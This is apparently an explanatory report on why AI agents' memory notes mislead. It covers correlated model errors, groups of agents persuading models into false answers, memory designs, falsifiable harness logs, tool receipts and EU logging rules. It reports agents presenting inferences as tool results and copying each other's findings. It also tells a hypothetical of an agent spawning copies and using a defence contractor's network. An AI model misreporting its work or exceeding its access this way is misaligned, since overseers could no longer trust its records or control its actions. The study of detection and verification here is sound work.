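In the AI Village, the agents that caught mistakes were often checking another agent's work. The operator of the accounts agent could set up a similar check by starting a second instance of its model and asking whether invoice 118 has really been paid. This would cost very little, and the second instance would have no earlier statement to defend. A person who wants such a reader has to find someone else. However, a reset also removes the instance that wrote the note, and copying lets several writers share one record.

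### Questioning the writer of an old note

An employer can ask a bookkeeper about an old note, but the instance running on Friday can only reason from the note's text. According to *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent has to rebuild even its identity from text in this way.

For the same reason, it is hard to hold an agent to a promise. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) points out that a model that gave harmful advice in one session does not remember it in the next and is not committed to correcting it. The paper uses the phrase "technically empty" for claims that a model has promised not to repeat a mistake. A harness can store a promise and load it into later contexts, but at least one AI Village agent did not follow a rule of this kind that was in its memory.

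*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the possible legal consequences with a story in which an agent speeds up a user's home internet by starting 17 copies of itself and consulting other companies' models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the AI agents involved no longer exist, and none of the others can identify which instance approved the change.

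They argue that the law needs "thin" identity, which connects each action to a responsible human, and "thick" identity, which sorts agents into lasting units that have stable goals and that the law could reward or punish. Thin identity would settle who owes the supplier €2,400, since the firm answers for its agent, but it would not explain why the agent wrote "paid".

The operator could still test how often the model misreads "accepted", but only while the same model is available. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) tested four models for fairness and later tried to repeat the tests. Three of the four were no longer available under the same identifier or through the same access route. Google had reassigned one existing name to a different model. An operator who may want to run such tests later should use dated versions of a model and record which version wrote each note.

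### Several writers behind one name

Suppose the accounts agent has kept one memory file for six months, during which the operator has twice switched to a newer model and has sometimes run two instances at once. Every entry uses "I", whichever model or instance wrote it. An entry such as "I always confirm payments with the bank" may describe a habit of the first model that the current one does not have.

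*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) distinguishes five things a model's "I" could refer to: its weights, one instance, the model family with its successors, a goal, or a set of preferences. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) discusses a similar list of six, including the model together with the software around it. The record "I paid invoice 118" may therefore be true of the family but not of the instance that reads it.

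To check an entry, a reader needs to know which instance wrote it and what that instance had in its context. Two entries marked "paid" might come from two instances that each read the bank's reply, or from one that read the reply and another that read the first one's note. If both entries appear under one name, the reader can't tell which happened, though it greatly affects how much the second entry counts as evidence.

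### What a second witness is worth

Suppose that, before any witness answers, the supplier is equally likely to have been paid or not. Each witness gives the right answer 90% of the time, whichever answer that is. If one witness says the supplier was paid, the odds that this is true are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1.

If two independent witnesses say yes, the odds are 0.9 × 0.9 to 0.1 × 0.1, or 81 to 1. If the second only repeats what the first said, the odds stay at 9 to 1. Between these extremes, let the second witness repeat the first with probability r and judge independently the rest of the time:

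odds = [0.9 × (r + 0.9(1 − r))] / [0.1 × (r + 0.1(1 − r))]

For r = 0.6, the top is 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864 and the bottom is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, which gives 13.5 to 1.

| How often the second witness repeats the first | Odds if both say yes | Chance that the second contradicts the first when the first is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 81 to 1 | 90% |
| 10% of the time | 43 to 1 | 81% |
| 30% | 23 to 1 | 63% |
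| 60% | 13.5 to 1 | 36% |
| 90% | 9.8 to 1 | 9% |
| Always | 9 to 1 | 0% |

The odds fall quickly at first because independent witnesses are both wrong in only 1% of cases. If one witness repeats the other's answer just one time in ten, that rises to 1.9%. A colleague who countersigns a notebook page without having seen the experiment belongs in the last row.

If the second witness disagrees with the first, the odds return to even for every value of r below 1, because the second must have judged independently. A witness who often repeats the first will seldom object, but an objection deserves as much weight as one from a fully independent witness.

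This applies even if the second witness never hears the first. Two instances that both tend to read "accepted" as "paid" will agree just as if one had copied the other. In this simple model, r is also the correlation between the two witnesses' errors, so a measured correlation can be used as r.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, even though they are trained separately. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs of models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if their errors had been random. Models from the same developer shared more errors, as did accurate models from different developers.

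More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 pick the better of two answers. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. If two witnesses are each right 90% of the time and they agree, the odds that they are right are 81 to 1 if their errors are independent, but only about 14 to 1 if their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

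In *FinGREAT* (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra classified the same 483 passages of financial text. Each got 35 wrong, and 27 of those were the same passages. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only two or three. This overlap implies a correlation of about 0.75, which would lower the odds to roughly 11 to 1.

Larger panels help less than their size suggests. If the errors of n judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about this many independent judges:

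n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged how two sentences relate. By this formula, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent judges, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. Panels of human annotators were worth roughly twice as many independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%.

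Some of these shared errors may be correct answers that the answer key marks as wrong. Hossain and Kohli both measured error against human preferences or majority opinions, so their models may sometimes have had the better answer. But mistakes in the key are unlikely to explain all the shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) removed the 5.5% of questions whose key looked doubtful, and the models' average errors changed by only about 5%.

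Their study also compares copies with different models. They had 15 open models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and measured the errors in powers of ten. The errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two estimates from the same model and 0.59 between estimates from different models. Thirty copies were therefore about as informative as 1.1 independent estimators, and averaging their answers typically reduced the error by 1.7%.

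The copies answered before any discussion, so they did not influence one another. Once Fortuna and Bertalanič subtracted a model's average error on a question, the remaining errors were essentially uncorrelated. The copies were independent draws from a model that was wrong in the same direction every time, and averaging their answers can remove the random part of the error but not the part they share. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may behave differently.

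A second model can still be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested seven sets of questions, mostly reasoning problems, and found that agreement among different models picked out correct answers better than asking a single model to judge them. Agreement among models also beat repeated sampling from one model on the sets that were not already close to solved. Accuracy matters as well as independence, though. In the experiments of Hossain and colleagues, the errors of the strongest models correlated at only 0.07 with those of small open models, but the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. A panel that included them was more independent but slightly less accurate than the three leading models alone.

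### When a group agrees on something false

Witnesses lose even more of their independence once they talk to each other. Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, studied this with an experiment named after the Mandela effect, in which many people share the same false memory. (The name comes from the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.)

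Thirteen models first answered 4,838 multiple-choice questions alone. Each model then read a discussion in which other agents argued for the same plausible wrong answer. These agents were ordinary group members in some runs and had roles in others: one introduced the error, another added invented details, a third claimed that everyone agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubts before giving in. The model answered again either straight after the discussion or in a new conversation that contained only its own summary of it.

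The table shows how many of the answers that a model had got right alone became wrong.

| Model | Ordinary group, immediately | Ordinary group, from the summary | Group with roles, immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 53.3% | 49.4% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |
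| Qwen3 235B | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |

GPT-5 mostly recovered once the discussion was gone, but Claude 3.5 Haiku kept nearly all its new errors and Llama 3.1 8B made more. A reset therefore doesn't reliably remove errors that a group has persuaded an agent to accept, because they may survive in the summary.

The published results for the fourth combination, a group with roles followed by a summary, are inconsistent. GPT-5 got 17.6% of the questions wrong on its own and reportedly changed 1.7% of its correct answers with this combination, so at most 19% of its answers could be wrong. Xu and colleagues report 39.3%.

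Ordinary groups became more persuasive as they grew, up to about seven members. Groups with roles had the most influence at six members. When these groups had nine or more, the models made fewer errors than they had alone. The researchers suspect that such heavy coordination made the models more critical.

They also tested ways to make models more resistant. With an ordinary group, prompting GPT-4o to rely on its own knowledge first and to justify any change of mind cut its rate from 46.0% to 17.8%. Prompting it instead to examine how the others were trying to persuade it cut the rate to 26.5%. Averaged over their tests, the defences reduced the effect by 74%.

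Training a model to resist group pressure can make it too resistant. Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 99.5% of its correct answers when faced with a misleading group with roles, and only 18.2% after training on examples of resisting such a group. But when the group argued for the right answer, the retrained model still gave up 38.5% of its correct answers. Adding examples of accepting good advice cut this to 1.1%, while the rate with a misleading group rose only to 21.5%.

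The group members had been told to mislead, so these rates show how easily models give way, not how often groups of agents go wrong unprompted. The questions were also about general knowledge, which a model can partly check against its training, but it can't check the status of invoice 118 that way. An accounts agent that trusted its existing beliefs would keep relying on the false note and might resist correction from a colleague who had seen the rejection.

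Agents that mean well can also come to agree without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič let their models read each other's estimates and revise them over three rounds. The spread of estimates within a team shrank by 93%, but the error its members shared hardly changed. Models that revised their estimates without seeing anyone else's improved at least as much. Doug and Mira, who confirmed each other's suspicions through one account, likewise had less support than their agreement suggested.

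### Repeating an analysis blind

Copies are most useful as witnesses when the operator controls what they see. A bookkeeper who has concluded that invoice 118 is paid can't reread the bank's reply as if for the first time. A new instance of the model can, if it receives the reply, with its status of "accepted", but not the earlier instance's note that the invoice is paid. The harness could ask 100 such instances whether the money has reached the supplier. If 30 answer that the reply doesn't establish this, the operator has found an ambiguity that the note left out. If all 100 say yes, they may share the habit that led the earlier instance to write the note.

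Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, used this method on a much larger scale. They gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading data and six hypotheses about the market. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours. A comparable study with human researchers had involved 343 people and the equivalent of 27 years of work.

The agents reached different results, mostly because they made different reasonable choices. For trading volume, 95% of the variation came from whether an agent measured it in dollars or shares. A reader of any single report might not have known that this choice mattered. But the agents used a narrower range of methods than the human teams, so there may be choices that no copy would question.

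The agents had to be kept apart because, in trial runs without isolation, they found and copied each other's results. Written reviews by other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged, but the spread collapsed once agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. An instance that has already read "paid" in the note may imitate it in the same way.

*An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) applied stricter rules to 324 published papers. The agents that rebuilt a paper's data were not allowed to test its main claim, and no agent checked its own work. An agent also had to finalize the list of alternative analyses before any agent ran them.

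The operator's wording can also commit a new instance to a conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents with opposing personas reached opposite conclusions from the same data, and human experts who did not know about the personas found no major errors on either side. An instance told to "confirm that invoice 118 was paid" is therefore a worse witness than one asked what the bank's reply shows.

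A copy can sometimes produce new evidence by doing something the first instance did not. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes a program that analysed an agent's failed run and reported that changing one decision would have fixed all the later checks. In another run, the same agent had made that other decision and still failed all eight checks. A person who read only the first run would probably have believed the analysis.

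### The same conversation, a new instance or another model

Few experiments compare all three kinds of reviewer. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6, including code, tutorials and scripts for talks. Reviewers then searched for the errors over 900 sessions. The study scored them with F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its findings that were planted errors, so a reviewer can't score well by flagging everything.

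| Reviewer | F1 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in the original conversation | 27.1% |
| The same, reviewing a second time | 21.7% |
| New instance of Claude Opus 4.6, with the original request | 23.8% |
| New instance of Claude Opus 4.6, with the work only | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the work only | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the work only | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with the work only | 32.1% |

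Only the repeated review in the original conversation was significantly worse than a new instance that saw just the work. *Cross-Context Review* (2026), an earlier paper on part of the same data, concludes that a second look helps if it happens in a new session. The results give little support to the stronger claim that a new instance beats a first review in the original conversation.

A mixed pair of reviews, one by a new Claude instance and one by GPT-5.4, found 56.7% of the errors, while reviews by two new Claude instances found 42.7%. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so part of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. New Claude instances scored better on code, and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

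These figures need some caution. Song could not check the records of the Claude reviews against the models' raw output and excluded one doubtful run. The work was in Korean, but many reviews by new Claude instances were in English, so the matching program may have missed some of their correct findings.

Tests on medical images also favour checking by a different model. In *PROVE* (2026), the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was 0.73 when models checked their own answers and 0.82 when another model checked them. The other model was always GPT-5.4, which scored 0.80 even on its own answers, so its ability again explains part of the difference.

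*Verification Mirage* (2026) separates the two explanations more cleanly. Six models judged every wrong answer that any of them had given, without being told which model had written it. Models tended to accept their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the analysis allowed for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. In experiments by Khullar and colleagues, a fresh context removed models' leniency towards code they had just written, but it can't remove a blind spot that the writer and the reader share.

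### Access to the original evidence

Even a reader with perfect judgement can't correct an error if the text it reads contains no trace of the truth. In *FinVeriQA*, Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) changed one figure in each passage taken from company filings and had a small Mistral model answer a question about the passage five times. With the correct passages, the most common of the five answers was right for half of the questions. With the altered passages, it was never right, but the five answers agreed with each other about as often.

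The researchers then compared two ways of catching these errors. A check against the passage the model had read caught 35% of them, and a check against the original passage caught 77%. For a small DeepSeek model that reasons before answering, the figures were 68% and 90%. The rates for the second check are an upper limit because it always had the correct passage, which someone would have to find in practice.

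A copy of the accounts agent can therefore offer some independent judgement, but it has no independent evidence unless the operator provides some, such as the bank's current records.

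## Tests of record systems built for agents

The note about invoice 118 doesn't point the next instance to the bank's reply or give it a reason to look. Several research groups have built record systems that address this problem. Some improve the notes an agent writes, and others add records that the agent can't write.

### Original text and summaries

The simplest remedy is to keep the original text and let the agent search it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) tested this on 50 invented 50-turn conversations, each with four planted facts. GPT-4o mini gave exact answers for 14.0% of the facts when it worked from a summary updated as the conversation grew, and for 89.5% when it could search the original passages. The test favoured the original text because it asked for small details, which summaries tend to drop.

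*Beyond Static Summarization* (2026) points out that an agent writes its summary before it knows what a later task will need. On Tuesday no supplier had complained, so the transaction number for invoice 118 seemed unnecessary.

According to *When Does Memory Help Multi-Trajectory Inference for Tool-Use LLM Agents?* (2026), storing the original text also takes no extra model calls, whereas writing a reflection takes one call per run and extracting facts takes one per step. However, the agent later has to find the right passage in a long record and read it.

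The results are less clear for lessons about how to do a task. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 Mini scored 18 without memory and 23 with general workflows that a model had drawn from past runs. With an append-only store of short accounts of those runs, it scored between 44 and 51, depending on how many accounts it saw. But GPT-5 Mini scored 59 with the workflows, higher than it did with all but one of the ways of using the store.

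### Notes that link to their evidence

An agent can also keep both the short note and the long record, with a link between them. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) introduces WikiTrace, which does this for lessons from past tasks. After each run, a model writes up to three lessons and an account of why the run succeeded or failed. Each lesson identifies the run it came from and links to both the account and the full record.

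On a new task, the agent first receives all the lessons. Its instructions are to follow the links if a lesson lacks a needed detail, conflicts with another lesson or came from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails.

Lee and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on eight sets of tasks, which ranged from simulated household chores to customer service for a shop. Besides the average score, they measured how often memory made the agent fail at something it could normally do:

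regression = P(task failed with memory | task usually solved without memory)

| What the agent had | Average score | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | 9.7% (on a repeat run) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 6.5% |
| The same lessons with links | 90.2 | 4.5% |

An agent without memory failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had usually solved, so some regression is due to chance. Links raised the score by 3.2 points and the cost of each task by 17%.

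Reading the evidence probably accounts for only part of this gain. The lessons-only agent was never told to question its lessons. For three of the five benchmarks, Lee and colleagues looked separately at runs in which the agent with links opened none of them. In those runs, it still did better than the lessons-only agent and reported using fewer of the lessons. The instruction to check may therefore have made it more selective.

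The agent opened links in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. What it read changed its plan in 43% of the runs in which it opened a link. The runs with a changed plan beat the lessons-only agent by 8.3 points, compared with 4.4 points when the record only confirmed the plan or was not used. The agent chose when to open links, so the runs may also have differed in other ways.

For invoice 118, a link would lead from the word "paid" to the bank's reply, where the next instance could read "accepted". But at first none of WikiTrace's reasons to follow a link would apply, because the note looks complete, agrees with the other notes, and came from a run that appeared to succeed. The agent would probably look only after the supplier complained. Even then, the link would lead to Tuesday's reply, not to the bank's later rejection.

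Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a link makes it possible to check a lesson but does not verify it. When they had a model diagnose the remaining failures, it attributed 13 of WikiTrace's and 26 of the lessons-only agent's to lessons that were wrong or didn't fit the task. WikiTrace also puts every lesson in the agent's first message, so the prompt grows with the memory. A larger memory would need a search step, which could miss the right lesson.

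### Checking every change to the memory

WikiTrace leaves the checking to whoever reads a lesson. Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, instead trained a model to make fewer mistakes when it writes. The model reads a long text in pieces and can add, revise or delete memory entries after each one. During training, a second model scores every change on three points:

- **Coverage:** whether the memory keeps the important information from the new piece.
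- **Preservation:** whether valid older entries survive intact.
- **Faithfulness:** whether the new piece or the earlier memory supports what the model wrote.

The model being trained proposes eight versions of each update. If the best and worst scores differ by enough, training makes the best version more likely and the worst less likely. Each change needs its own score because the final answer can be correct even after a bad edit that does harm later. In one example, another memory system placed Voltaire in the 17th century, although the source had him in the 18th.

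Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini judge the changes that TRUSTMEM and other systems made to their memories. The table gives the share of changes with each kind of error. The figures for the best other system are calculated from the reductions the paper reports.

| Error | Best other system | TRUSTMEM | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission: important information is missing | about 13.5% | 8.08% | 40.1% |
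| Corruption: a fact is distorted | about 0.7% | 0.14% | 79.1% |
| Hallucination: nothing supports the entry | about 0.02% | 0.01% | 50.0% |

The hallucination rate halved, but only from about two changes in 10,000 to one. Omissions were far more common and remained a problem. In HaluMem, a separate test with long conversations, TRUSTMEM made 47% of the required updates correctly and missed 49%. Zep, one of the memory products that Kwon tested, also made 47% correctly.

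Training the four-billion-parameter model took about two days on 32 Nvidia H100 chips. An operator could use a small model like this to keep the notes while a larger one does the work.

TRUSTMEM can still accept an error because it counts earlier memories as support for new ones. On Tuesday, a careful checker could compare "paid" with the bank's "accepted" and object. By Friday, the earlier memory contains the word "paid", so a new summary that repeats it is faithful by TRUSTMEM's definition. The checker is also a language model and may read "accepted" the same way the writer did.

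### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

An operator can delete a bad lesson once somebody notices it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, argue that this may come too late, because the lesson can already have shaped other records. They call the process error reproduction:

1. The agent reads a faulty rule and acts on it.
2. The harness saves a record of what the agent did.
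3. A model later studies that record and writes a new rule with the same fault.

Deleting the first rule after step 3 changes neither the record nor the new rule. Suppose the accounts agent has a rule that accepted orders need no follow-up. Its records will then show many orders it never followed up, and a model that looks for good practice in those records could easily write the rule again.

The Anti-Persistence method stores records of past runs and their outcomes, but not lessons drawn from them. Before each task, the system finds similar runs and either shows them to the agent or has a model turn them into advice. The advice can include actions that worked, a plan or warnings about past mistakes. The system discards the advice after the task.

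To choose between these options, the system looks at how each one did on similar tasks. It scores every attempt as follows:

reward = y − 0.05κ

Here y is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed, and κ is the number of extra model calls used to write advice (0 or 1). Advice therefore has to raise the success rate by more than five percentage points to justify the extra call. The system also gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried.

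The researchers tested three open models on household tasks, online shopping and simple science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, with its memory growing as it worked, and then attempted new tasks.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of runs, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
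| Records of runs and lessons | 49.3% |

In a more direct comparison, the system wrote advice the same way but either stored it for later tasks or discarded it. Discarding it was better in all four settings, by 28.0 points for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks but only 3.3 points for Qwen3 Coder Next.

Writing new advice for each task did not increase the number of model calls. Across the nine combinations of model and benchmark, Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for records alone and 10.2 for lessons alone.

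The evidence that errors lead to new errors is weaker than the evidence that discarding lessons helps. The researchers called a rule suspect if agents that retrieved it did worse than agents that didn't. In most of the six settings examined, rules that came from runs with a suspect rule in the context were suspect more often than other rules. But the agents that retrieved suspect rules may have done worse because their tasks were harder.

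These results seem to conflict with those for WikiTrace, where lessons alone raised the average score by 7.5 points compared with no memory. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues wrote all their lessons once, from runs without memory, so no lesson could influence the run that produced the next one. They did not test whether links to evidence would still help after ten rounds of updates.

Anti-Persistence has limits. The record of a run includes what the agent wrote during it, so the agent's remark on Tuesday that invoice 118 is paid would stay in the store next to the bank's reply. The method also discards good lessons along with bad ones, though the researchers suggest that outside verification might justify keeping some lessons.

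### Who writes the log

WikiTrace and Anti-Persistence both assume that the record of a run is accurate. The harness writes that record, not the agent, and usually nobody checks it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, and the other 13 had nothing comparable.

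A common protection is a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it. If someone later edits an entry, the codes no longer match. Dai and colleagues added such a chain to one harness. They then made the harness write false records that omitted the model's reply in 14 runs and included an invented sentence in another 14. The chain passed verification every time because nobody had changed the records after the harness wrote them.

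Records can also be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for programming tasks, accepts one tool call per turn. If a model requests several at once, the harness rejects the whole reply, prompts the model for a single call, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejected replies were missing from the records of 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. The rejected calls never ran, but the record does not show that the model attempted them.

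Careful reading doesn't reliably reveal that a record has been altered. Dai and colleagues gave three models a set of records, some of which had one small change, such as a failed test marked as passed. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the genuine ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 85% of the altered records but wrongly suspected 42% of the genuine ones.

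The proposed remedy is a second record, called a ledger. A separate program stores every message between the harness and the model, and logs every process that starts and every file that changes. Software then compares the ledger with the harness's own record. An item found only in the ledger means the harness left something out, and an item found only in the harness's record means the harness added or changed something.

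In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before the runs began. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations. The check for additions flagged none of the 84 genuine records, while the check for omissions flagged 15, all because of SWE-agent's missing replies. Results depend heavily on the rules. In an earlier test, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations but wrongly flagged 37 of 115 genuine records until the researchers added exceptions for text that a harness may legitimately write.

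The comparison takes about 230 lines of code, plus a short set of rules for each log format. As stored, the ledger took up 2.78 times as much space as the records it checked. It also shifts the need for trust to whoever controls the ledger, so the researchers fetched the model provider's own copies of 708 calls. All of them matched the ledger.

### Receipts for single tool calls

A full ledger helps someone investigate a run afterwards. The harness can also issue a receipt for each tool call, so that a false claim can be caught before anyone acts on it. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that issues such receipts. After a tool runs, the harness records the tool's name, the time, codes computed from the input and output, and a few facts such as an amount or the number of results. It then signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never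 sees.

The model then writes its answer and marks each claim as something a tool returned, an inference, a statement from an outside source, or a report that nothing was found. The software compares each claim with the receipt the model cites for it. If that receipt doesn't exist, the claim is clearly false.

Basu tested this on 1,800 scripted answers in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a planted error.

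| Planted error | Share detected |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had found something | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
| A wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as a tool's output | 82.3% |
| A cited page that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, but the rates for the six types of error average only 87%. The two figures should match because the test contained equal numbers of each type. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers and added less than 15 milliseconds per answer. Real mistakes may be subtler than the ones planted in the test.

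The accounts agent's mistake is one of the harder kinds, an inference presented as a tool's output. Marking "paid" as an inference would at least tell the reader that the bank did not use that word. If the agent marks it as the bank's reply instead, the software has to detect that it differs from "accepted", the value the bank actually returned for that field.

*Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes a stricter system for checking an agent's claims to have changed something. A separate program signs the receipts, and each claim must match a receipt from the current turn before the answer reaches the user. The receipts also distinguish calls that the software rejected before running them from calls that ran and failed. This matters for payments because a call that failed while running may still have reached the bank.

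A genuine receipt can also end up attached to the wrong claim. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by linking the claim to the exact passage that supports it, the steps that led to it, and the version of the source that the agent saw. Without these links, the agent could support its note about invoice 118 with the receipt for invoice 117, to which the bank had replied "settled", even though the receipt and its signature were both valid.

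### What a log entry proves

Even a perfect log is evidence only of what passed through the harness. It can prove that the agent emailed the supplier on Wednesday to announce the payment, but that email is not evidence that the bank moved any money. The log can also prove that the bank's system returned "accepted", but not whether the bank then carried out the order.

Search results are easy to misread in the same way. Suppose the agent searches the firm's email for a rejection notice and finds none. A receipt can prove that the search ran and returned nothing, but the agent may have typed the wrong invoice number, or the bank may send such notices by post.

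In Basu's results, 1.3% of the answers that NabaOS rated "fully verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data. In those cases, the receipts were valid and the agent had reported the data correctly.

### When a source label helps

Labels can separate the bank's words from the agent's, but they are useful only if they track reliability. As with the owner's reply to Doug and Mira, a label's usefulness depends on how much more often it appears on true claims than on false ones. Suppose the harness puts "copied from the bank's current records" on 95% of the true claims about payments and 5% of the false ones. Seeing that label multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 19. The label "written by the accounts agent" appears on nearly every note, true or false, so seeing it barely changes the odds. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, labels likewise helped only when they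 tracked which records were true.

If three internal web pages copied the agent's weekly summary, their three labels would look like three separate confirmations. *Epistemic Guard* merges such copies before anything enters the memory.

The reader also has to use the label, and models do this poorly. Dai and colleagues asked their model readers to quote the evidence for each answer and say whether it rested on more than the agent's own words. The models overstated how often it did by 18 to 55 percentage points. Giving them the ledger as well hardly changed how often they found the fault in a run, and most of what they cited from the ledger was still the agent's own words.

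It is therefore safer for software to act on the label. For example, the harness could mark an invoice as paid only if the entry has a receipt with the status "settled". The agent could still write anything in its notes, but other programs would rely only on the checked field.

### Checking the world before acting

A receipt from Tuesday can't show what the bank did on Thursday. For that, the agent has to reconcile its notes with the bank's current records, much as an accountant does at the end of the month. The harness could require this every time the agent is about to pay an invoice or tell a supplier that it has paid:

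1. Find the transaction number in the raw log, since the note may have left it out.
2. Ask the bank for the order's current status.
3. Show the agent the bank's answer next to the note.
4. Block the action if the two disagree, and correct the note.

For invoice 118, the bank would answer "rejected", and the agent could pay the supplier instead of arguing.

Dai and colleagues tested a similar check on computer code. They altered a harness so that it reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in the log. The ledger's copy of the messages repeated this false report and misled a model that read it. But the ledger also held the exit code, a number that a program returns when it stops to indicate success or failure. The exit codes revealed the false report in all 11 runs in which a test had failed, and they raised no false alarms in 14 runs with accurate reports.

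For agents whose tool calls the harness can't see, Basu suggests opening every page they cite and repeating their calculations, which adds 200 to 500 milliseconds. NabaOS caught 78.4% of invented citations by reopening the cited pages, but this check can fail if a page has changed or blocks the request.

Neither experiment compared agents that must check their notes before acting with agents that may act on them unchecked. Kwon's test comes closer, since agents told to distrust their notes became useful again only once they had a staff directory to consult. This suggests that telling an agent to distrust its notes is of little use unless it also has another source to check.

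A check can still mislead. An exit code shows that a test passed, but the test may check the wrong thing. A supplier's ledger may list the invoice as settled only because a clerk believed the agent's email. A result can also go out of date, since the bank might reject an order an hour after the agent checks. Checking takes time and sometimes costs money, so an operator would probably reserve it for actions that are hard to undo.

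### Logging duties in the EU

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor how it works in use. Article 19 requires the company that provides the system to keep the logs it controls for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws set a different period. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system.

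The duties cover only high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as screening job applicants and judging whether a person is creditworthy. Annex I covers products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts. An agent that only pays a firm's invoices would probably fall outside both lists.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amending law of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Official Journal of the European Union published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. It has been in force since 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new dates appear in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026:

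| High-risk systems | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead write the high-risk requirements, including the duty to keep logs, into the EU's machinery rules.

These articles require logs but allow the provider's own software to write them. A harness with the same gap as SWE-agent's could produce a log that looks complete. The Act also doesn't require an agent to consult its log before it acts, so a system could meet all three articles while its agent kept relying on the note that invoice 118 was paid.
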